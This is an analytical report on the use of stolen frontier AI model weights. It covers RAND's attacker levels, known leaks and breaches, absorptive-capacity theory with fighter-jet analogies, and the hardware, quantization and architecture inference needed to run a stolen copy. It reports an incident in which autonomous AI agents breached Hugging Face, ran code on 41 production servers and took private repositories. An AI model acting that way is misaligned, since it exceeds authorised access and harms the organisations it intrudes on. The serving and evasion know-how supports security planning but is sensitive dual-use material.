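# What rival states, firms and criminal groups can do with stolen AI model weights

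## What stolen weights contain and what they leave out

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, can have hundreds of billions of them or more, which its developer stores as a file. Anyone who copies that file has a copy of the model, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original keeps working. Governments and AI companies worry about such theft because leading models are expensive to make, some could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and a thief can run a copy where the developer can't monitor it or switch it off.

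To use the stolen file, however, a thief also needs chips, software and people who can make the two work together. Rival states, firms and criminal groups have these in very different amounts. How much a theft is worth to each of them depends on what the file already contains.

### How training produces weights

A model starts out with random weights. Training software feeds it text cut into tokens, the units (often a word or part of one) in which a model takes in and puts out text, and has it predict each next token. The software then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the prediction, and shifts the weight a small step that way:

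new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

These steps, repeated over trillions of tokens, turn random numbers into a model that can write French or debug a program. A leading developer trains its model for months on thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend.

A thief who copies finished weights avoids the cost of both the final training run and the failed experiments before it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are old, and RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), puts the growth of training compute for frontier models at roughly fivefold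 a year. The cost of a final run also leaves out the developer's earlier work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final run of its V3 model and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments; analysts cited in the follow-up study put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

Running a finished model to produce output is called inference, and it is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price the $78 million reported for GPT-4's training would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. (RAND's own conversion, $0.0065 "per word", should read per thousand words.)

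A thief can also train the model further. Fine-tuning is a short round of training that changes a finished model's behaviour or fits it to a task. Continued training is a large-scale effort to make the model more capable, and it requires resources closer to those of the original developer.

All the worked examples that follow use the same hypothetical stolen model. It has 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights) at one byte each, so the file takes up 2 terabytes. It is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token, in this case 100 billion. By the usual rule of thumb, inference takes two arithmetic operations per weight in use, or 200 billion per token, and training takes about three times as many. Copying the file out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. RAND counts size as an advantage for the defender,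 since a transfer that large is easier to spot or block.

### Inside the file and outside it

The file consists of tensors, which are grids of numbers, one or more for each component of the model. In a common public format, a header lists every tensor's name, dimensions and number type, and the raw numbers follow. For example, a tensor named "layers.0.attention.wq.weight" might measure 4,096 by 4,096, which makes about 16.8 million weights for one piece of the first layer. An engineer can learn a lot from this list, and RAND thought that a thief might infer the architecture, the model's underlying design, from the structure of the weights. But developers don't have to use a public format or readable names. An internal copy may be split into thousands of pieces to suit the developer's own machines, or it may be encrypted, in which case the thief also needs the key.

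The tokenizer, which converts text into numbered tokens and back, is usually stored separately from the weights, as are the settings that describe the architecture. These files are small but important, and a thief who takes only the large weights file may miss them.

Serving code, the software that runs a model reliably and efficiently for many requests at once, is a larger gap. It has to split the model across accelerators and keep them all busy. Free serving software exists for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but it may not fit an unreleased design. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats weights, training data and the code to run a model as separate things that a developer can publish or hold back. An intruder can also get some of these without the others, depending on which systems they reach.

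Stolen weights don't include the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list harnesses among the techniques that raise a model's capability without retraining, so the same weights will probably do worse in a thief's improvised harness than in the developer's product. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Some of these refine the model for particular tasks by changing its weights, so the thief gets the improvement with the file. Others let the model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers, and the thief benefits from these only as far as the available chips allow.

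Stolen weights leave out some safeguards that a thief would be glad to do without. The filters that screen requests and answers, and the monitoring that gets abusive customers banned, run separately on the developer's servers. Training can also make the model itself refuse harmful requests, and that tendency is in the weights.

The file also contains no usable copy of the training data and no account of the methods. This hardly matters for running the model, but it matters a lot for building a better one, because developers carry their methods over from one model to the next, while a stolen file stays as it was on the day of the theft. "Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A file ready for deployment usually also lacks the optimiser state,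 which is the set of running averages that training software keeps for each weight and uses to resume an interrupted run.

RAND thought these gaps would not hinder a thief much. It named only two prerequisites for abusing stolen weights, the computing power for inference and the architecture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further and write that a frontier model's file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability" with no additional research and development. They contrast this with stolen training methods, which are worth little to anyone without the compute, data and engineers to apply them.

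The paper seems right about research, since a thief with the weights has nothing left to discover. But the thief still needs hardware and engineering. An operator can reach a cost like half a cent per thousand tokens if it already has accelerators and a working serving system, and a thief may have neither. Weights, like the methods the paper discusses, depend on complementary resources, though to a lesser degree, and that degree will differ between a state laboratory and a gang of extortionists.

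### Who could take the file

RAND sorted possible thefts into five levels of operational capacity by the people, time and money behind them. Each level sets a rough upper limit on what the thieves can do and includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks |
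| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
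| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, so one state can appear at several of them. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. Insiders have far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they start with access to sensitive systems.

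The scale rests on judgement, and the 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed much more about which attacks were feasible at OC1 to OC3 than at the two state levels. Eight of the study's 38 attack methods were probably out of reach below OC4. The budgets may also be misleading for states, because an intelligence agency that already has its tools and footholds pays much less for one more operation than developing them from scratch would cost.

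The main limitation of operational capacity here is that it measures the ability to steal the file, not the ability to use it. A disgruntled engineer counts as OC3 but owns no data centre, while a firm with thousands of accelerators may have no hackers. The thief could also pass the file to someone else to use.

### The public record

According to the International AI Safety Report, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but weights have leaked. RAND counted one clear case and one debatable case of a near-frontier model leaking permanently. It cites LLaMA, a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, researchers in Meta's case and early customers in Mistral's, and copies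 spread from there.

One partial exception came in October 2026, when intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. They first used internal credentials, then came in through an outside cloud provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company found an impact on "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. A Chinese account of the company's bulletin, 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), specifically lists unfinished model weights.

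It is less clear whether the intruders took the weights. 杨 lists data that they accessed illegally, while Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions stolen "AI-specific data" but not weights. The weights were from customers' unfinished models. Some may have been adapted from files that anyone can download, since one customer, Notion, had been using Fireworks to serve open-weight models. 杨 reports that the intruders wanted access tokens for language models to resell on the black market, so the weights do not seem to have been their target.

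Another intrusion, in July 2026, hit Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent system, and reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and several credentials. The agents were OpenAI's, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A weights file doesn't contain private code of this kind, but an intruder who can reach one may well be able to reach the other.

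None of this is a confirmed theft of a leading developer's finished model, and as far as press coverage shows, none had come to light by early December 2026. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that states have not stolen one. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most state-grade intrusions run for years before anyone finds them. The lack of reports is somewhat stronger evidence about criminal groups, which would probably leave traces because they have to sell, extort or publish to make money.

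### Evidence from neighbouring cases

Few thefts of model weights are on record, so most evidence about what a thief could do with them comes from other kinds of case. Leaks are the closest match because they show what outsiders do with weights they were never meant to have. But when LLaMA's weights leaked, Meta had already described the model in a paper and published code to run it. Someone who stole an unreleased model would not have that help.

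Open-weight releases supply many more cases, with measurements of the hardware and skill people need to run a large model, strip its safeguards or train it further. But they make a thief's job look easier than it is, because a developer who publishes weights normally publishes the tokenizer, settings and instructions too. Thousands of users then solve problems in public, while a thief has to work in secret. A thief may therefore fail with a stolen model even where outsiders have succeeded with an open-weight model of the same size, but if the outsiders struggled, the thief probably will too.

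Unauthorised access, such as the resale of hijacked accounts, shows what criminals want from AI models enough to go to some trouble for it. It doesn't show whether they could run a model themselves, because the victim's provider runs it for them. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a similar limit as evidence. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation in September 2026. The firms would not have needed the weights file to do this.

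Older technology thefts offer decades of evidence about what the recipients managed to build, which no AI case can yet match, but they resemble the theft of weights less closely. Someone who steals plans for a jet engine still has to build the engine. A weights file is the finished product, and further copies cost almost nothing. A country's failure to build the engine may therefore be a poor guide to running a stolen model, because it makes the task look harder than it is, but a fair guide to how hard it is to build the model's successor.

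## Absorptive capacity and whether the idea fits model weights

RAND's scale ranks thieves by their ability to steal a weights file. The closest idea in the literature to the ability to use the file is absorptive capacity, the ability to put outside knowledge or technology to use. Management scholars developed the idea for firms, and scholars of military power later applied it to states that buy, copy or steal weapons technology. Only some of their conclusions apply to model weights, because a weights file differs from a stolen blueprint in several ways.

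### Why outside knowledge takes inside knowledge

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. They drew partly on psychological studies suggesting that people take in new facts by linking them to old ones. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning it as their first programming language.

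A firm's research therefore produces both discoveries and staff who can understand other people's discoveries. The harder the outside knowledge is to learn, the more research a firm needs to have done before it can use it. Cohen and Levinthal also mention, in one sentence, the opposite extreme, where anyone could use the knowledge without special expertise and a firm's own research would make no difference to its ability to absorb it. Running a copied model may come fairly close to this case.

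Cohen and Levinthal doubted that firms could simply buy absorptive capacity. New staff and consultants are of limited help when their work has to fit in with everything else the firm does, because much of what they need to know is specific to the firm and takes time to learn. A single well-read recruit also achieves little if colleagues can't follow the explanation. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, which Cohen and Levinthal called "lockout". Catching up costs more the longer the firm waits, and by then it may no longer know enough to recognize what it has missed.

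The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, set out in his book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, holds that how readily a state takes up a military innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and organisational change, which helps explain why few navies operate them. For a stolen model, the money would go mostly on chips and electricity, and the organisation would need people who can run the model and others who can use its output.

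### Why stolen designs may help less than they once did

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that latecomers to advanced weapons no longer gain much from copying what others paid to invent. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that copying gives latecomers an advantage, and the paper counts Horowitz among those who thought the hardware itself fairly easy to copy.

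Their argument starts from the growing complexity of combat aircraft. An aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of ways parts can interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of parts. If any two parts could clash, 300 parts would make about 45,000 possible clashes, and 300,000 parts would make about 45 billion. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

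More complex weapons are harder to copy. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a carmaker, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Gilli and Gilli think such a quick move into weapons is no longer possible, because weapons makers now need tools, test facilities and staff that civilian industry doesn't have. The Soviet Union, for example, learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but making them took milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets had.

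Complexity also makes more of the relevant knowledge tacit, meaning know-how that people gain through experience and can't fully write down. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States failed repeatedly to remake a material codenamed Fogbank for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. The effort took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. Such knowledge is also spread across whole organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruited one of them would get only a small part of the project's knowledge.

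Gilli and Gilli conclude that stolen designs help less than they used to. Mauro Gilli told Gady in an interview for The Diplomat that having the designs was still much better than not having them, but that they may be out of date, omit details or lack guidance on making the parts work together.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

They test the argument by comparing two rising powers. One is Germany. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought, which made every existing battleship obsolete. German yards had little more than a decade of experience with advanced warships, and the German navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design. Even so, Germany matched it within three to five years, partly because its steel and chemical firms could apply their existing skills to armour and shells. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shots hit, against 2.45% of British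 ones.

China had far more help in copying American stealth fighters. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including fighter designs. That is about 25 times the size of the 2-terabyte model in the worked examples. China also recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies, bought foreign engines to study and obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft. It started work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017. According to Gilli and Gilli, the J-20 was still inferior to the American F-22, with underpowered engines and a shape that was easier to detect from the sides and rear. China had spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015 without solving the problem.

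They also estimate that copying made the J-20 only 14 to 20% cheaper than the F-22. But the prices they quote, $100 to 120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, give a saving of 16 to 30%.

The comparison supports their claim that copying has become harder, but two cases are too few to show that complexity is the reason. Their evidence on the J-20 is also uneven. The engine trouble is fairly well documented, but little was known about the aircraft's radar and data systems, so they inferred weakness in those systems from reports of problems with its flight control software.

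### Objections and later progress

The political scientist Robert Farley objected in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* that the two cases were not alike, because Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technology while stealth came from cutting-edge research. Farley thought precision-guided weapons would be a better modern parallel, and China seems to have mastered those. Missiles also spread more easily than fighters. Farley added that the argument left out export controls, patents and the legal arms trade, which may transfer technology better than spying.

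Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day and relied on new turbines and fire-control systems. They added that the F-22 also improved on earlier aircraft. This is a fair answer about the two cases they chose, but it doesn't address missiles. Their theory seems to fit some technologies much better than others, so whether it applies to model weights depends on which of those technologies the weights resemble.

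Farley also pointed out that China was second only to the United States in stealth. The reply in The Diplomat was that second place may be of little use, because a fighter has to hide from enemies searching for it and a few loose fasteners can give it away. Most uses of an AI model depend less on matching the best. A stolen model that runs at half the original's speed can still write software or translate documents, although a hacker may gain less from it if defenders have already used the same model to find and fix their weaknesses.

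There is also evidence that China gained a lot by copying. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to the absorption of foreign technology, but notes that advanced systems are hard to copy. *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research* (Cheung, 2014) says that access to former Soviet technology in the 1990s may have helped parts of the defence industry advance by one or more generations. That access included factories, scientists and engineers, which fits the idea that tacit knowledge travels with people. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* cites a 2016 US Air Force view that stolen documents had let China reverse-engineer many aircraft components, saving millions of dollars and a great deal of time. Components may be easier to copy than whole aircraft.

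China has made visible progress since 2019. In November 2024 it unveiled another stealth fighter, the J-35A. The aircraft looked so much like the F-35 that the head of the US Air Force hinted at where the "blueprints" had come from, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Blueprints' for China's New Fighter Similar to F-35, Air Force Chief Says*. On 26 December, footage appeared of two new tailless designs, which Erickson (2024) called a great leap in *The J-36 and Shenyang Stealth Fighters*. An analyst for the Lowy Institute (2025) wrote that these aircraft promise to outperform the F-35.

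This progress is consistent with Gilli and Gilli's claim that China could not catch up quickly or cheaply, and they explicitly did not say that it would fail. Footage of a prototype reveals little about its engines or software, and *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (Gargagliano, 2025) still doubted that China had matched American stealth. But the progress weakens Gilli and Gilli's broader forecast that America's lead would last. China can now use the know-how it spent more than twenty years building for one aircraft to develop the next. A state that struggles with its first stolen model may likewise find the second easier.

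### A product that runs

China had the most trouble with production, a step that a thief with finished weights can skip. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's design, whereas a copied file is exact. The weights also reflect the tacit knowledge of the engineers who trained the model, so a thief can benefit from their judgement about data or training methods without knowing what it was.

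The thief does need that knowledge to build a better model, and people disagree about how much of it is tacit. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, at the end of 2024, the historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, asked Lennart Heim of RAND whether improvements in AI methods were like recipes that anyone could copy, or whether they depended on know-how that even a full blueprint would leave out. Miller was unsure. Heim said the chip industry clearly depends on such know-how. Thieves have taken designs from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, but the designs are not enough because technicians learn to run the machines by working beside experienced colleagues. Heim thought this might apply less to AI, since the field is much younger.

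Heim also remarks that someone could walk out of the right San Francisco party with ideas that make training far more efficient. An idea that one engineer can pass on in conversation is secret but not tacit, so a spy can steal it. This is a better argument that AI depends less on tacit knowledge than the field's youth is, because people in a young field may also have had less time to write things down. But running a training system across thousands of chips for months probably involves more tacit know-how, like ASML's.

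Heim also called stealing weights a shortcut that reduces or even bypasses the need for GPUs. This applies to training a model, but running it still requires GPUs. Heim said in the same conversation that a country short of chips might serve one million users instead of ten million.

Companies are also writing down more of their tacit knowledge, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a US congressional commission (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). AI agents work better when they can read such knowledge, so firms that adopt agents are turning it into files. Lohn gave the example of keeping an advanced chipmaking machine running, which takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Once the know-how is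 in files, an intruder could copy it along with the designs.

Lohn does not measure how far this has gone, and notes on how to fix a machine do not replace years of fixing it. But AI developers are among the heaviest users of agents, and much of their work already consists of code, experiment records and messages. An intruder who stole these along with the weights would be missing much less than one who stole only the weights.

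### Theft, motive and the cost of the original

Studies of absorptive capacity often treat acquiring a technology and using it as a single ability. Cheung, for example, divides the process into acquisition, assimilation, transformation and exploitation, and counts espionage as acquisition. For model weights, it is better to treat acquisition and use separately, and operational capacity already covers the theft.

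Motive also matters, separately from capacity. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), part of a dispute over suicide bombing, Gilli and Gilli stressed that armed groups differ in their tactical incentives to use the method as well as in their capacity to adopt it. Similarly, a state or gang that does not use a stolen model may simply have no need for one. Lohn describes China's incentives to steal American AI as mixed. Its companies compete mainly by giving away models that are good enough for many purposes, and its government blocks American AI services. But the strongest models are becoming useful for hacking, and theft may be the only way to examine one that its developer has not released.

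The cost of training a model also doesn't show how hard a stolen copy is to use. The model in the worked examples takes about 600 billion arithmetic operations per token to train, so training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Using 40 trillion tokens would double the training cost and probably produce a better model, but the file would still be 2 terabytes and running it would still take 200 billion operations per token. A thief could therefore run the better model on the same hardware.

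### Five steps from file to use

A single score for absorptive capacity would hide too much, because a thief may be well equipped for one use of the weights but incapable of another. The five steps below were devised for this report and are not an established scale.

| Step | What the thief achieves | What it mainly takes | Threshold or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy | The model gives correct answers at a usable speed | Memory for the whole file, working software and someone who can fit them together | Threshold |
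| Run many | The model serves many users or agents at once | More accelerators and electricity, and skill in serving | Scale |
| Adapt | The model refuses less or does a chosen task better | Fine-tuning skill, suitable examples and some extra hardware | Mostly threshold |
| Extend | The model becomes more capable than the version the thief stole | Training methods, data and many accelerators | Threshold in know-how, then scale |
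| Apply | The output leads to an intrusion, a product or a weapon | A harness and whatever else the task needs, such as customers or a laboratory | Varies with the task |

Some requirements for using stolen weights are thresholds. A thief with half the necessary memory, for example, can't run the model at a useful speed. Others are matters of scale, where every addition helps, so a thief with ten times the accelerators can produce roughly ten times as many tokens.

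The steps don't have to come in this order. A criminal group could run one copy and apply it to writing fraudulent messages without ever adapting it. The older theories fit some steps better than others. Running one copy is closest to Cohen and Levinthal's extreme case, in which outside knowledge takes no special expertise to absorb. Extending the model is most like building a fighter from stolen plans, since the thief has to make something new without the people who made the original. Horowitz's point about organisation matters most for applying the model.

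### Engineers without chips, chips without engineers

Suppose a small team of skilled engineers steals the model but has no accelerators. They can study the file, work out the design and prepare the software, but they can't get answers at a useful speed. They mainly lack money. If they can buy or rent enough hardware to run one copy, they pass the first threshold and can probably adapt the model too. Renting is risky because it puts the stolen file on someone else's computers.

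Thieves can run more copies of a stolen model only as fast as they can pay for more chips. Training it further would still be far beyond their means, even if they knew how. One trillion tokens of further training would take as much computation as generating three trillion tokens.

Suppose the thief is a company with thousands of accelerators but nobody who has run a large model. How well it can use the stolen model depends on how unusual the design is. If the design resembles a published one, free software may run it with little trouble, and the company could soon run many copies by repeating the set-up across its machines. If the design is unfamiliar, the company may get nothing useful from its accelerators. The model might also run with a wrong setting and give fluent answers that are worse than they should be. Without experts, the company may not notice, which is the failure to recognise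 value that Cohen and Levinthal described.

A company with stolen weights could hire people to run the model. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that firms can buy absorptive capacity by hiring, but this concern applies less to running a model than to most work, since a few contractors could do it without knowing much about the rest of the business. It applies more strongly to extending the model, which needs a team that has learned to work together.

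So a shortage of chips limits the engineers roughly in proportion to its size, while a shortage of engineers may barely affect the company or may stop it completely. The two could fill both gaps by working together, but each would have to trust the other to keep the theft secret.

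## Getting one copy to work

The engineers without chips and the company without engineers would both start by trying to run one copy of the model. Calculating how much memory that takes requires only a few numbers, but the software work is harder to predict.

### Memory and rent

The amount of memory follows from the size of the model:

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

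The worked examples use a reference model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each, so its weights take up 2,000 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre accelerator, has 141 GB of memory. A server usually holds eight of them, so two servers have 16 × 141 = 2,256 GB, enough to hold the weights with 256 GB to spare.

Conversations take up most of the remaining memory. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The size of this store, called the KV cache, varies several-fold per token between designs. Suppose the reference model needs 100 kilobytes per token, and the serving software takes 4 GB on each chip. That leaves about 190 GB, enough for 19 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. A few agents working through a large codebase could fill that space.

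Published set-ups fit the rule. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's older H100 chips, at 80 GB each, holds only 640 GB, so the model should need a second server. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the team behind the free serving program SGLang, uses pairs of H100 servers for its plainest set-up. It also mentions a single server of eight H200s, with 1,128 GB in total, as a modest alternative.

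Kimi K2.6, a more recent model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, provides a looser check because Moonshot's test servers had more memory than a single copy requires. Models in the K2 family have about a trillion parameters, and at half a byte each the weights need a little over 500 GB. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a full round of tests on two servers, each with eight H20s, a slower Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Even with the smaller version of that chip, which has 96 GB, one server holds 768 GB.

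Renting 16 H200s for a year comes to about 140,000 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H200 at $6.88 an hour on 28 November, or about $964,000 for the year. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) put it at $4.56 in early September, or about $640,000. The two reports may measure prices differently, but such chips were clearly scarce in the autumn of 2026. A medium-sized company or a successful criminal group could afford either sum, and for a state it would be trivial.

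### Why reading the weights limits speed

To generate one token, the chips have to read from memory every weight used for that token. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes per second, so 16 of them can read about 77. The reference model uses 100 GB of weights per token, which limits a single conversation to about 770 tokens per second. At that speed the chips would be doing about 150 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of their capacity. Real systems run far below this limit because the chips also have to exchange results at every layer of the model.

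The arithmetic units have so much spare capacity that it is more efficient to answer many users at once. The chips read a weight once and apply it to every conversation in the batch, so each extra conversation adds little time. As the batch grows, though, every user waits longer for each token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which accompany a public benchmark of AI chips, describe a trade-off that every serving system has to make between the speed each user sees and the total output per chip.

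A mixture-of-experts model needs very large batches before it becomes cheap to run. The reference model uses only 5% of its weights for any one token, so it needs a twentieth of the computation of a model that uses all of them. DeepSeek-R1, a sibling of V3, has a similar ratio, with 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, according to vLLM, the project behind another free serving program. But the reference model picks different experts for each token, so the thief has to keep every expert in memory. With 100 conversations in a batch, nearly every expert is in use, and the chips have to read almost the full 2,000 GB on each pass, which they can do about 38 times a second. A hundred users would get at most 38 tokens per second each, or 3,800 in total, only five times the ceiling for one user.

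A thief with few users therefore pays a lot per token. Sixteen H200s cost about $110 an hour at the November price. If a lone user gets 50 tokens per second, that comes to about $600 per million tokens. With 100 users at 20 tokens per second each, the cost falls to about $15 per million. To match RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, the two servers would have to produce about 6,100 tokens per second. That would take far more than 100 simultaneous conversations, which might not fit in the spare memory.

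Downing (2026), in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*, reports that a firm paid $13,200 a month to run an open-weight model on rented chips. That was twice its bill for Anthropic's Claude, and the firm could not beat DeepSeek's own price. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that running open-weight models on rented chips costs only $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, but it assumes the chips are always busy. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that rental prices rose during 2026 while token prices fell. Running a stolen model on rented chips has therefore become a worse bargain for anyone who could buy access to a comparable one.

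A thief can also run one copy slowly and cheaply from ordinary computer memory. A large server can hold 2 terabytes of it and read it at roughly half a terabyte per second, which limits the reference model to about 5 tokens per second, or some 430,000 a day. That would be very slow for an agent that has to read and write a great deal to finish a task, but fast enough for someone who wants a few hundred pages of text by the next day. Running one copy therefore always requires enough memory to hold the model, but a thief who can wait doesn't need accelerators.

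### Storing the weights in fewer bits

A thief can shrink the model by rounding its weights, which engineers call quantization. At half a byte (4 bits) per parameter, the reference model takes 1,000 GB instead of 2,000 and fits on one server of H200s. The chips also have half as much to read for each token, so the model can run up to twice as fast. The table gives the rent for whole servers at EconoTimes' November prices ($6.88 an hour for the H200 and $2.95 for the H100).

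| Chip | Bytes per parameter | Chips | Total memory | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1 | 16 | 2,256 GB | $964,000 |
| H200 | ½ | 8 | 1,128 GB | $482,000 |
| H100 | 1 | 32 | 2,560 GB | $827,000 |
| H100 | ½ | 16 | 1,280 GB | $413,000 |

The older chips were cheaper for this purpose in late November, although spreading the model over twice as many of them makes the engineering harder.

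Rounding a model's weights reduces its accuracy. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, although small groups of weights usually share a scaling factor that recovers some of the detail. Developers can train a model to adjust to the rounding before they release it. Moonshot did this by fine-tuning its K2 Thinking model at 4-bit precision, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*. A thief who rounds a finished model without further training will probably lose more accuracy.

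The loss can also be hard to notice. Moonshot includes competition mathematics problems in its tests because long answers reveal damage from rounding that short benchmarks miss. A thief who tries a few questions and gets good replies could easily overlook it.

### Working out the design

The software must first match the model's architecture. Tensor names and sizes show much of it, but some settings can't be inferred from the sizes. For example, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers could belong to 32 attention heads (units that look back over earlier text) of 128 numbers each, or to 64 heads of 64. The sizes also don't show which simple function the model applies between layers, or how many experts it uses for each token.

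An engineer can test guesses about a setting by running ordinary text through the model. The model should predict the next token much better with the right setting than with a wrong one, so trying ten options for a single unknown setting takes little time. Finding the right settings is much harder when several are wrong at once, because the output may still be nonsense after the engineer corrects one of them.

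Contributors to a thread on the forum LessWrong, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, disagreed about how hard it would be to work out the missing architecture. One thought that a thief could identify which standard function a model used by trying each one and running benchmarks, but could not recover the whole design of a frontier model by brute force. Another guessed that the work could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the developer had built in. For comparison, this contributor said that getting Google's open-weight model Gemma to work properly had taken a decent-sized effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from.

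The guess covers too wide a range to be of much use for any particular model. The upper end applies if the thief has to reinvent entire algorithms from the weights alone, which is unlikely. Both contributors expected someone who could steal the weights to get at least part of the code as well, and with the code, recovering the design is fairly easy. A thief who can copy only a little besides the weights would therefore do best to take the code that runs the model, which is tiny by comparison and could save months.

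### Splitting the model and keeping the chips busy

Once the engineers have the design, they have to divide the model among the chips. They can cut each grid of numbers into slices, so that every chip does part of every calculation and the chips combine their results. This is simple, but the chips have to communicate constantly, and some grids don't divide well. One dimension in DeepSeek-V3 is 18,432 numbers long. Cutting it 32 ways gives slices of 576, which don't divide evenly into the blocks of 128 that the chips process efficiently.

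For a mixture of experts, engineers can instead put different experts on different chips and send each token to the chips holding the experts it needs. This makes room for larger batches, but some experts are used much more than others, and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. DeepSeek dealt with this by making extra copies of the most used experts. In tests on V3, which has 256 experts per layer, LMSYS added 32 copies and used DeepSeek's software to place them. Balancing the load this way made the model generate output about two and a half times as fast.

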